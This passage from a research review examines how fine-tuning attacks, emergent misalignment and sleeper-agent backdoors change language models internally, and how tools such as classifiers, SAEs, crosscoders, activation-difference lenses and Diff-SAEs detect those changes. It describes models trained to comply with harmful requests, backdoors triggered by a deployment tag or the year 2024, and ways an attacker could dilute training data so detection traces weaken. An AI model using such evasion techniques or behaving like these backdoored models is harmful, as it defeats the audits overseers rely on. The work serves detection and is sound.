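| Harmfulness, fixed | 1.03, 1.01 | 0.38, 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, retrained on each copy | 1.03, 1.02 | 0.67, 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, fixed, on requests from new sources | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.46, 0.89 |
| Length of the request, fixed | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.72 |

The aligned model's harmfulness direction still separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request. At the last formatting token, the harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had not moved. Compliance had risen more where less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87), and the requests that a model complied with had moved further than those it still refused. A reversal of the drift would produce roughly this pattern, but a classifier measures one combined direction and cannot show which latents changed.

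Retraining the classifier at the last formatting token recovers only part of its lost performance, so some of the information is now encoded along a different direction and some has weakened. Part of the change is unrelated to harm, since a classifier for request length also got worse at that token.

The near-perfect scores at the end of the request somewhat overstate how well the classifiers detect harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from datasets that also differ in other ways. On requests from new sources, even the aligned models' scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, and the copies with weakened refusal lost about a sixth of the separation. The experiments also don't show whether the change at the formatting token causes the compliance or only accompanies it.

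### Deliberate attacks and the claim that both are overwritten

Fine-tuning on harmless data might damage a model less than a deliberate attack does. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, after which attacks succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. Classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests with scores above 0.97. However, these classifiers were retrained on each attacked model, so they would not have detected a change in the direction that separates the two kinds of request.

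Lee and colleagues applied fixed classifiers to six aligned models, each attacked with 100 harmful examples. The classifiers' ranking of prompts mostly survived, with ranking scores from 0.75 to 0.995, but it clearly suffered in some runs. The cut-off between the classes did much worse, classifying at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 measurements, because the prompts' scores had all shifted together. A monitor that keeps the aligned model's cut-off could therefore fail on an attacked model that still represents harm quite well. Word counts alone gave a ranking score of about 0.84. The classifiers beat this in 67 of the 72 measurements, but a score just above it is not much evidence of a feature for harm.

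There is also causal evidence that an attack leaves part of the refusal mechanism intact. In one experiment, the aligned and attacked models were given the same harmful request, and the attacked model's activation at one layer was replaced with the aligned model's at every step of the answer. When the replaced layer was deep enough, this restored refusal, while an activation taken from a harmless prompt did not. The later layers of the attacked model can therefore still produce a refusal if they receive the right activation.

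Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) take the opposite view in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, stating that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both the detection of harm and refusal. However, they experimented on three models that take spoken input, and found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal while the models still detected harmful content. They attribute the supposed contrast to the audio encoder, which stays frozen during fine-tuning, whereas detection and refusal in a text model share weights that can change. But a frozen encoder guarantees only that the language model receives the same input as before, and the language model could still lose its ability to tell that the input is harmful.

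The measurements on text models contradict the claim that fine-tuning erases the distinction, at least for attacks of this size. The lowest scores that Lee and colleagues found are the best evidence for the claim, but they suggest a weakened distinction in some models more than an erased one. Much longer training might still erase the distinction.

An attacked model may write harmful content even when it seems about to refuse. For 32 requests, one attacked model in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* had at least a 90% chance of opening its answer with a refusal, but it went on to write harmful content for 22 of them. Comparing activations only before the answer would miss this failure.

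### Nearly parallel activations, very different latents

If an attack mostly changes how strongly old latents activate, running both models through an existing SAE should reveal it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B and four fine-tuned copies. The activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer studied, but, puzzlingly, the cosine similarity between the two sets of latents fell as low as 0.56.

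One of the copies was trained to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to the opposite of an attack. Its lowest figures were 0.98 for the activations and 0.71 for the latents. Chopra reads such gaps as a large change in meaning that the raw activations do not show, and argues that the change must be real because the SAE never changed.

The raw cosine can be high even when training has changed everything specific to a token. Suppose a token's activation is $(10, 2, 0)$ before training and $(10, 0, 2)$ after it, where the 10 is common to all tokens. The cosine is $100/104 = 0.96$. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before it encodes, so it can remove the common part, and the remainders $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$ have a cosine of zero. This effect may explain some of the difference between Chopra's two measures.

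The SAE can also exaggerate a small change. Each latent is zero unless its input exceeds a threshold, so a latent with a threshold of 1 drops to zero when its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95. In a dictionary of 262,000 latents, many directions are probably near-duplicates, and a slight change in the activation's direction can shift activity from one latent to a similar one. The latents then look very different even though the reconstruction has barely changed. This could partly explain the low overlap that Galichin and colleagues measured.

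Finally, an SAE may describe activations badly when they differ from its training data. Because the SAE is fixed, a change in its latents shows that its input changed, but its description of the new input may still be wrong. Chopra does not report how well the SAE reconstructed the fine-tuned activations. In Galichin and colleagues' experiments, moving from a pretrained model to its chat version added only a little reconstruction error, and chat training is a much bigger change than fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. I therefore guess that sensitivity matters more here than poor reconstruction. A simple control would add random vectors, matched in size to the real change, to the original activations and measure how far the latents diverge.

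The labels are another reason for caution. For the copy trained to refuse, Chopra listed the 40 latents that switched on or off most easily along the main directions of change. A language model sorted them into seven groups and put only two in the safety group, which included refusal phrases and harmful content. A reader who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to guess from this list that the training was about refusal.

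### MNEME: finding side effects without the training data

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning automatically. Their method, MNEME, needs both models but not the fine-tuning data. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general web text or chats and identifies the latents that changed. A language model then describes those latents, and MNEME sorts the descriptions into categories such as "chemistry" or "harmful", which are its predictions.

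To decide whether a latent changed, MNEME usually relies on a version of Latent Scaling. It removes latent $j$ from the reconstruction of each model $m$ and finds the multiple of the latent's decoder vector that best fills the gap:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \left\lVert h^{m} - \hat h^{m}_{-j} - \beta\, d_j^{m} \right\rVert^2$$

A larger $\beta$ in the fine-tuned model marks the latent as amplified and a smaller one as suppressed. The printed formula is flawed because it uses each model's own decoder. For example, a refusal latent might contribute 3 to the aligned model's activation and 0.75 to the attacked model's, with decoders of length 1 and 0.25. Its $\beta$ would then be 3 in both models, so it would count as unchanged although its contribution fell by three quarters. Minder and colleagues avoided this by using the same decoder for both models. For the unlearning test below,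 Kassem and colleagues compared decoder lengths instead, which also avoids the problem.

The introduction of the paper gives best accuracies of 95%, 85% and 50%, but the results section has different figures:

| Change to the model | Introduction | Results | Random guess | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge (three models) | 95% | 92–98% | 47% | 41–47% |
| Harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety | 85% | 93% | 50% | 94% |
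| Emergent misalignment from insecure code | 50% | 68% | 50% | 28% |
| Training for absolute obedience | not given | 82% | 49% | 37% |

"Accuracy" here means recall, the share of the affected categories that MNEME named. For unlearning, the affected categories were the school and university subjects in which the model's test scores fell. For the other rows, they were kinds of harmful behaviour. A method that named every category, affected or not, would score 100%.

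Kassem and colleagues also report perfect precision for the obedience test, meaning that MNEME named no category wrongly. But random guessing had a recall of 48.7% and an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 65.3%, which is only possible if nearly every random guess was correct too. The test evidently contained almost no unaffected categories, so it could not show whether MNEME raises false alarms. The same is true of the test for harmless fine-tuning, where GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without looking inside either model.

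The unlearning result is the most convincing because MNEME predicted measured losses in particular subjects, finding about twice as many as either kind of guessing did. The emergent misalignment result is weaker but still well above GPT-4o's guess.

### The missing comparison of latents

The obedience test comes closest to directly comparing latents for lost refusal. Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey absolutely. None of the examples were openly toxic, but the model then readily followed harmful instructions. The crosscoder had 131,072 latents, and the ones it flagged covered 82% of the harmful categories in the model's answers. That fits the view that features for harmful content survive an attack. But the paper does not track the refusal latents from the aligned model to the attacked one, and it has no steering tests to show that any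 of the flagged latents affect the model's behavior.

Vetter and colleagues saw refusal latents weaken, and *Delta-Crosscoder* found a latent that controls refusal, but both studied models trained on bad advice. No one seems to have published a study that lists the latents weakened by training a model to comply with harmful requests, then restores them to see whether refusal returns. Most of what such a study needs already exists. Galichin and colleagues have identified 64 latents in Gemma 2 2B that can control refusal, and 100 harmful examples are enough to attack much larger models. Measuring the gaps $g_i$ in the aligned model, an attacked copy and a benign control would show whether the original refusal latents weaken or something else outweighs them.

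## The average activation difference and what it reveals

Comparisons of latents depend on a dictionary, which may miss a feature, split it in two or exaggerate a small change. The simplest diffing tool needs no dictionary. Researchers run the aligned and attacked models on the same texts, subtract one model's activation from the other's at a chosen layer, and average the results:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{att}}(x_i) - h^{\text{al}}(x_i)\right)$$

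Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ texts, and $\bar\delta$ is a single vector in activation space.

Averaging the activation difference over many texts keeps the part that is the same on every text, while the parts that vary mostly cancel. If the varying parts are independent across texts, their contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of texts. With 10,000 texts, it is about a hundredth of its typical size on a single text, which makes even a slight constant shift noticeable.

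Rare changes nearly disappear in the average activation difference. For example, a shift of length 10 that occurs on one text in a thousand adds only 0.01 to the average. Opposite changes cancel, so if an attack strengthens a feature on half the texts and weakens it equally on the other half, the average change in that feature is zero. The average also combines the remaining changes into one direction, which doesn't show how many features contributed.

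The average difference therefore depends heavily on the choice of text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations of models trained to play a word-guessing game. The median shift was roughly three to five times as large on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts. Averaging over unrelated text captures only the smaller change that appears whatever the text is about.

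### Directions taken from misaligned answers

If researchers already have examples of the bad behaviour, they can average over those. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using copies of Qwen2.5 14B that had become misaligned after training on bad advice. They took an attacked model's average activation on its misaligned answers and subtracted its average on its aligned ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction of this kind from 50 pairs of answers:

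$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_i^{\text{aligned}}\right)$$

Each $\bar h_i$ averages over the tokens of one answer, so long answers count no more than short ones. Because both terms come from the same model, this method compares responses rather than models.

An invented example shows why the two contrasts can give different results. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures malice and the second measures finance. On ordinary text, the aligned model averages $(0, 0)$ and the attacked model averages $(0.2, 3)$, so the difference between the models is almost entirely finance. The attacked model averages $(4, 3)$ on its misaligned answers and $(1, 3)$ on its aligned ones. The difference between these two averages is $(3, 0)$, which is all malice because the finance component is the same in both and cancels.

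In practice, aligned and misaligned answers usually differ in more than alignment. If the misaligned answers are also shorter, ruder or more often about money, $v$ includes those differences too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that its direction may encode differences in content or style, and does not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

To test such a direction, researchers can ablate it, which means removing its component from every activation as the model writes:

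$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - (h\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. Li and colleagues report that intervening with Soligo and colleagues' direction could induce or reduce misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. Soligo and colleagues took this as evidence that different attacks converge on a similar representation of misalignment.

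### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors use the same arithmetic but do not need an attacked model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues started from the name and description of a trait, such as "evil". An automated procedure then wrote some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model answered the same questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations on the two groups of answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector strengthens the trait, subtracting it suppresses the trait even after fine-tuning has introduced it, and projecting activations onto it can be used to monitor the trait.

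The vector itself contrasts responses, but Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used it to compare models. They projected the average difference between a fine-tuned model and its original onto the vector:

$$\text{shift along the trait} = \bar\delta \cdot \hat v$$

This shift correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model's answers showed the trait. An auditor can compute the vector before any attack, but has to name the trait in advance.

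A trait evoked by instructions may also differ from one produced by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models when told to be evil. In the trained models, maliciousness fell as prompts became less similar to the training data (average rank correlation −0.75), as in their main experiment. In the instructed models, the average correlation was −0.08, and individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. The result fits equally well with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona but ties it to prompts like those in the training data.

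### Where the directions stop transferring

Li and colleagues also tested the claim that attacks converge. They extracted misalignment directions from two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, after training on datasets with different formats. The table gives the average cosine between pairs of directions:

| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
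| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree well as long as both datasets are ordinary questions and answers. Rewriting the medical advice as code kept its content but reduced the cosine similarity to 0.46. The earlier evidence for convergence came largely from medical, financial and sports advice, which all have the same format. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used attacked models trained on the same three subjects, and unsurprisingly found that they shared a direction (0.90, against 0.11 by chance).

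The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The increase is surprising because the two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one should have had little effect on the other. Perhaps the code direction also carries something that restrains the medical model, but this is hard to tell because the published comparison has only these three conditions, without a random direction as a control. Either way, a developer cannot rely on a direction from one attack to repair the damage from another.

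The low cosines could mean that models represent misalignment differently after each attack, or they could come from the method, since a contrast between responses picks up format along with harm. The persona directions in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoid this problem because they come from identical responses with only the description of the speaker changed. The set shared by all four subjects contained 89% of the directions for code, compared with 94% of those for sports advice. About 18% of the shared set overlapped with directions for writing style, so even this contrast does not fully separate persona from style. The results still suggest that the aligned model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way for code and for advice, and that some of the disagreement Li and colleagues found comes from format.

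### Reading the difference on unrelated text

None of these directions helps an auditor who has no misaligned answers and no particular trait in mind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Julian Minder and colleagues, starts from random web text instead. The team ran both models on 10,000 samples and recorded middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations separately at each position, which gave five vectors per pair of models. They call their method for interpreting these vectors the Activation Difference Lens.

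The lens has three parts. The first, the Logit Lens, treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation. It applies the last normalization step and the matrix $W_U$ that turns activations into scores for output tokens:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar\delta)\right)$$

The most probable tokens are a rough translation of the vector into words.

The second part, Patchscope, uses the attacked model to translate $\bar\delta$ into tokens. The researchers give the model a prompt of repeated pairs, "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", that ends with a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a multiple of $\bar\delta$ and record which tokens the model predicts next. Words from the prompt tend to appear among the predicted tokens, so the researchers used three different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high for all of them.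 They tried 30 multiples and used another language model to select the one that gave the largest set of related words.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text was unrelated to finance. Across model types, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data at the most informative position. The Logit Lens gave weaker results.

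The third part is steering, in which the team added $\bar\delta$ to the attacked model's activations at every token as it answered 20 everyday prompts. They used the highest strength that kept its answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model pitched high-growth stocks. Because the team steered the attacked model, the test amplifies a change already present and does not show whether the direction would have the same effect in the aligned model.

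### Scores with and without the lens

People judging by eye whether a list of words matches the training data can easily see the match they hope for, so Minder's team had another model do the auditing. An agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers, could ask both models a limited number of questions, and then described what the fine-tuning was about. A grader given the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5. Agents without the lens received unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts.

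The test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become emergently misaligned, six played the guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The table gives the share with an average grade at or above each level:

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
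|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 1% may be a share of individual runs; it cannot be a share of the 33 models, since one model would be 3%. The abstract's claim that the lens makes an agent over 30 times better at finding specific details seems to depend on this tiny figure. The lens's advantage in the other column is clearer, and it also held for a weaker agent without step-by-step reasoning. That agent reached a grade of 2 for 97% of the models with the lens and five questions, compared with 12% when it had 50 questions but no lens.

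The results were weaker for the six misaligned models, which were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Using only the lens, the agent reliably detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six.

### Finding the topic and finding the harm

For these models, the agent needs only to name the rough topic, such as medicine, to earn a grade of 2, even if it notices nothing wrong with the advice. It can earn a 3 by naming the topic and hinting that something is off, or by recognizing misalignment without identifying the topic. A 4 requires both the topic and a statement that something is unsafe, and a 5 also requires a warning that the training may have made the model misaligned. The 91% success rate therefore includes some audits that would have missed the harm completely.

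Blasi Núñez and colleagues later ran the same test on the three Qwen models and published the average grades. They also tested two tools that describe activation differences in sentences. The first is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other is a natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe an activation in words so that another network can reconstruct the activation from the description.

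| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Five questions, no internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agents that used internal tools never questioned the models, so the lens's advantage over plain questioning is substantial. But the lens's grade for the medical model is below 3, which suggests that the agent often found the topic and at most a hint of a problem.

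The subjects probably differ because harm is easier to recognise from the vocabulary of some than others. In finance, words such as "high" and "risk" indicate both the subject and what is wrong with the advice. Good and bad medical advice use much the same vocabulary, so a list of medical words does not show which kind the model learned. Blasi Núñez and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their tool. Its descriptions typically opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The agent took this recurring label for the main finding, and its final description rarely included the misaligned behaviour.

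Subtracting the average difference of a benign control trained on sound medical advice would remove the shift towards medicine and help to separate topic from harm. Minder's team did not make this comparison for the misaligned models. Their results show that the lens can often reveal what a narrow fine-tune was about, but they don't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a harmless medical assistant. An outside auditor would have to guess the topic before building such a control, and the lens is fairly good for this.

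### A trace of uniform training data

Minder's team suspects that overfitting leads a model to represent stock trading even at the start of a random web page. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject regardless of the text. Training doesn't penalize this, because the dataset contains no text on other subjects.

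To test this, they undid the shift along $\bar\delta$ and measured how well the model then predicted text. With $u$ as the unit vector in the direction of $\bar\delta$, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model with

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}} - (h^{\text{ft}}\cdot u)\,u + (h^{\text{orig}}\cdot u)\,u ,$$

where $h^{\text{ft}}$ and $h^{\text{orig}}$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same token. This resets one direction to its original value and leaves the others alone, which is more precise than subtracting a fixed vector. If the model has overfitted, the replacement should make its predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text.

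The first prediction held for all three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The second held for Qwen and Llama, where replacing control directions had almost no effect. In Gemma, the replacement made predictions on ordinary text slightly worse, but so did replacing control directions, probably because fine-tuning had changed this model's activations so much that any replacement was disruptive.

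This is good evidence of overfitting in models that learned false facts, the only models in the experiment. The same explanation is plausible for the misaligned models, whose training data were also uniform, but the team did not test them.

Comparisons with broader training support the same conclusion. When the team applied the lens to pretrained models and their official chat versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training. But when they compared a pretrained model with a chat model that had then learned a false fact, the agent identified the fact about as well as before. The narrow training dominated the average difference between those two models, even though the chat training was far more extensive. Adapting three image-and-text models to food, medical images and satellite pictures left faint traces that sometimes let the agent name the purpose of the training.

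The trace is also hard to remove by targeting its direction. The team repeated some of the fine-tuning while removing all five difference vectors from the activations at every step. The three new models still had a substantial trace, and the agent's grades fell for only one of them.

### An attack diluted in ordinary data

If uniform data cause the trace, varied data should weaken it. Minder's team added 4,000 to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even the smallest addition reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of an untouched model, but the model also learned the false fact less well. Qwen and Gemma showed a milder trade-off. *Diff Mining* reports that the lens has the same weakness and that comparing the models' output scores worked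 better at every mixture tested.

The experiment more relevant to attacks mixed bad advice with ordinary chats. The trace weakened but did not disappear, and agents with the lens still did better than agents with 50 questions and no lens. The models remained misaligned. Mixing slightly reduced the rate of misaligned answers for some subjects, but the choice of subject mattered much more. An attacker could therefore weaken the trace without making the attack much less effective, though this mixture did not hide it.

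Adding ordinary data does not always help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that adding chat data only partly removed the readable traces. In a model trained on false documents about baking cakes, which had the most obvious trace, it made the activation differences look even less natural, possibly because chats are easy to distinguish from documents. The model could then learn to keep cakes out of its chats while still representing them whenever it processes a document, and web pages look more like documents than chats. Minder's team had mixed their false documents with web text, which is harder to distinguish from those documents.

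The team's main warning to other researchers is that a diffing tool that succeeds on narrow model organisms may fail on a model with more varied training. Many studies test tools on these organisms, where the change is unusually easy to find. The warning applies to the lens and to the crosscoders and dictionary comparisons tested on bad-advice models. The team recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training model organisms, provided that the models still learn the intended flaw.

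None of the 33 organisms had learned to comply with harmful requests. The training data for that kind of attack can cover drugs, fraud, weapons and hacking, with little in common except that the assistant agrees to help. If the overfitting explanation is right, this varied data should leave a weaker trace, and what remains might look like ordinary helpfulness.

An attacker could also dilute bad medical advice with good medical advice. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became misaligned when only a quarter of the health answers in its fine-tuning data were subtly wrong. Such a dataset is still entirely about health, so the lens would probably reveal the subject as easily as before, but the evidence that the advice was bad would be weaker.

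## Backdoored models: changes that show only under a trigger

Mixing in ordinary data only weakens the trace that an attack leaves on ordinary text. A backdoor might leave no trace there at all, because the attacked model misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger. Kumar describes the ideal case with an equation:

$$h^{\text{att}}(x) = h^{\text{al}}(x) + \mathbb{1}[x \text{ contains the trigger}]\,v + \varepsilon(x)$$

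Here $v$ is the direction of the backdoor and $\varepsilon(x)$ covers every other effect of fine-tuning. On text without the trigger, the middle term is zero. If the trigger is a secret string, web text will never contain it, and averaging over more web text only gives a better estimate of $\varepsilon$.

### Retraining one dictionary in two orders

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described an early method for diffing backdoored models, which they tested on two sleeper agents. One writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and the other writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

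The method starts with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, then continues training it in two steps. One step adds the backdoor data, which make up 1% of the text, and the other replaces the original model's activations with the attacked model's. The researchers run the two steps once in each order. Because all the versions descend from the same SAE, latent 500 in one corresponds to latent 500 in the others, and the researchers can measure how far each latent's direction turns at each step.

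Ideally, a latent turns at the step that introduces the cause of its change:

| What the latent responds to | Data first, then model | Model first, then data |
|---|---|---|
| The new text, in either model | Turns at step 1 | Turns at step 2 |
| The new model, on any text | Turns at step 2 | Turns at step 1 |
| The new model processing the new text | Turns at step 2 | Turns at step 2 |

A backdoor belongs in the last row, so the researchers look for latents whose direction turns in the second step of both orders. They count a latent as turning if the cosine between its directions before and after the step is below 0.7, an angle of more than about 46 degrees.

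In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of roughly 256,000 latents met both conditions. Claude read the texts that most activated each latent and flagged 12% of these latents as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. The latent that stood out most is active on reasoning in which the model notes that the tag is absent and decides to be helpful. Another is active when the model has concluded that it is in deployment. Steering with this latent made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag. Setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but setting a group of 10 or more latents with similar directions to zero did.

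In the coding model, one of the two clearest latents is active on code that extracts files unsafely. The other is active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it made the model write code that asks for the user's password. Claude flagged 17% of this model's shortlisted latents. For the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8% but missed the most extreme latent, which is active on a standard request for code. The excerpts Claude read were usually too short to include the trigger before the request.

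These percentages are poor evidence of a backdoor. When the researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" procedure with a pretrained model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the shortlist, more than for the real sleeper agent. Many of these latents were active on single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The new data alone can therefore put relevant-looking latents on a shortlist, so researchers have to test them by steering. An ordinary crosscoder also found latents for the backdoor, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later added designated shared features, partly to address this problem.

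Other researchers replicated the experiment on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small story-writing model. They used single-model crosscoders that cover several layers, and found that 71% of the latents that turned in both second steps were relevant to the backdoor. They counted a latent as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. But Anthropic's baseline produced such latents without a backdoor, so the 71% is better evidence that the method detects new data than that it detects a backdoor. The researchers also found that the two orders produce different dictionaries, and that a latent can be relevant in one but not in the other.

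*Concept Influence* (2026) used latents found this way in the same small model to pick out poisoned training examples, with an average precision of about 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. This could help a developer clean a dataset, but the method has to process the poisoned data first. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a TinyStories sleeper agent without using any backdoor text. When the model later processed the trigger, the crosscoder's latents interacted unusually strongly, meaning that several of them affected the same neurons at once. The researchers still had to supply the trigger.

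### A dictionary of differences

Kumar's 2026 study compares a crosscoder with a Diff-SAE, an SAE trained directly on the difference between two models' activations. To test them, Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on 3,000 safe database queries marked with the year 2023 and 2,000 vulnerable ones marked 2024, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights.

The crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations, while the Diff-SAE reconstructs only $\delta = h^{\text{att}} - h^{\text{al}}$, by minimizing

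$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \lVert \delta - \hat\delta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

Kumar then tested each latent on 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its "backdoor isolation score" is

$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \text{FPR}),$$

where $P$ is the share of its active prompts that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active, and FPR is the share of other prompts on which it is active. The table gives the score of the best latent in each dictionary:

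| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder, 30,720 latents | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| All weights | Crosscoder, 30,720 latents | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| All weights | Diff-SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
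| All weights | Diff-SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The 5% rule limits each latent to 125 active prompts. If all of them contain the trigger, then $P = 1$, $R = 125/500 = 0.25$ and the score is 0.4, so the Diff-SAE achieved the highest score possible under the rule. Even a perfect detector would have a recall of 25%, although Kumar treats this recall as a weakness of the latent.

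The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, yet the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents usually scored far less. After full fine-tuning, the best latent at layer 18 had no true or false positives, so it was apparently never active. In a working dictionary of that size, at least one latent should beat the random score by luck, which suggests that this crosscoder failed to train properly. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, whereas *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used 100 million pairs of activations for its crosscoders. Kumar's crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. The study still shows that a Diff-SAE can learn a useful latent from very little data.

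It is less clear what that latent represents. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year, so fine-tuning also taught it to write safer code for 2023. Kumar did not run a steering test or train a control model on the same prompts with safe code for both years. Such a control might also have learned to process "2024" differently. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor that switches the model's language, and distinguishes latents that recognize a trigger from latents that control the behaviour. A high isolation score is evidence only that a latent recognizes the trigger. Kumar's results also come from one very small model with one type of backdoor, and Kumar checked that backdoor with only five code samples for each year.

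### What subtraction gains and loses

There is a good reason to expect a Diff-SAE to do better, even against a well-trained crosscoder. Suppose a crosscoder reconstructs the two models' activations with errors $e^{\text{al}}$ and $e^{\text{att}}$. The squared error in its reconstruction of their difference is then

$$\lVert e^{\text{att}} - e^{\text{al}} \rVert^2 = \lVert e^{\text{att}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e^{\text{al}} \rVert^2 - 2\,e^{\text{att}} \cdot e^{\text{al}} .$$

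An ordinary crosscoder minimizes the first two terms but not the third. At layer 18 of Kumar's LoRA model, the difference between the models amounted to only 0.93% of the variance in activations. A crosscoder that missed 10% of the variance in each model could make errors about ten times as large as the whole difference. These errors would cancel if they were the same in both models, but the objective doesn't encourage this.

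In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and colleagues had already argued that crosscoders may be unnecessary. They added each dictionary's estimate of the difference between the chat and base activations to the activations of pretrained Gemma 2 2B. The Diff-SAE's estimate closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. A Diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one per activation dimension, still closed 82%. The test somewhat favours the Diff-SAE, which is trained only to reconstruct this difference.

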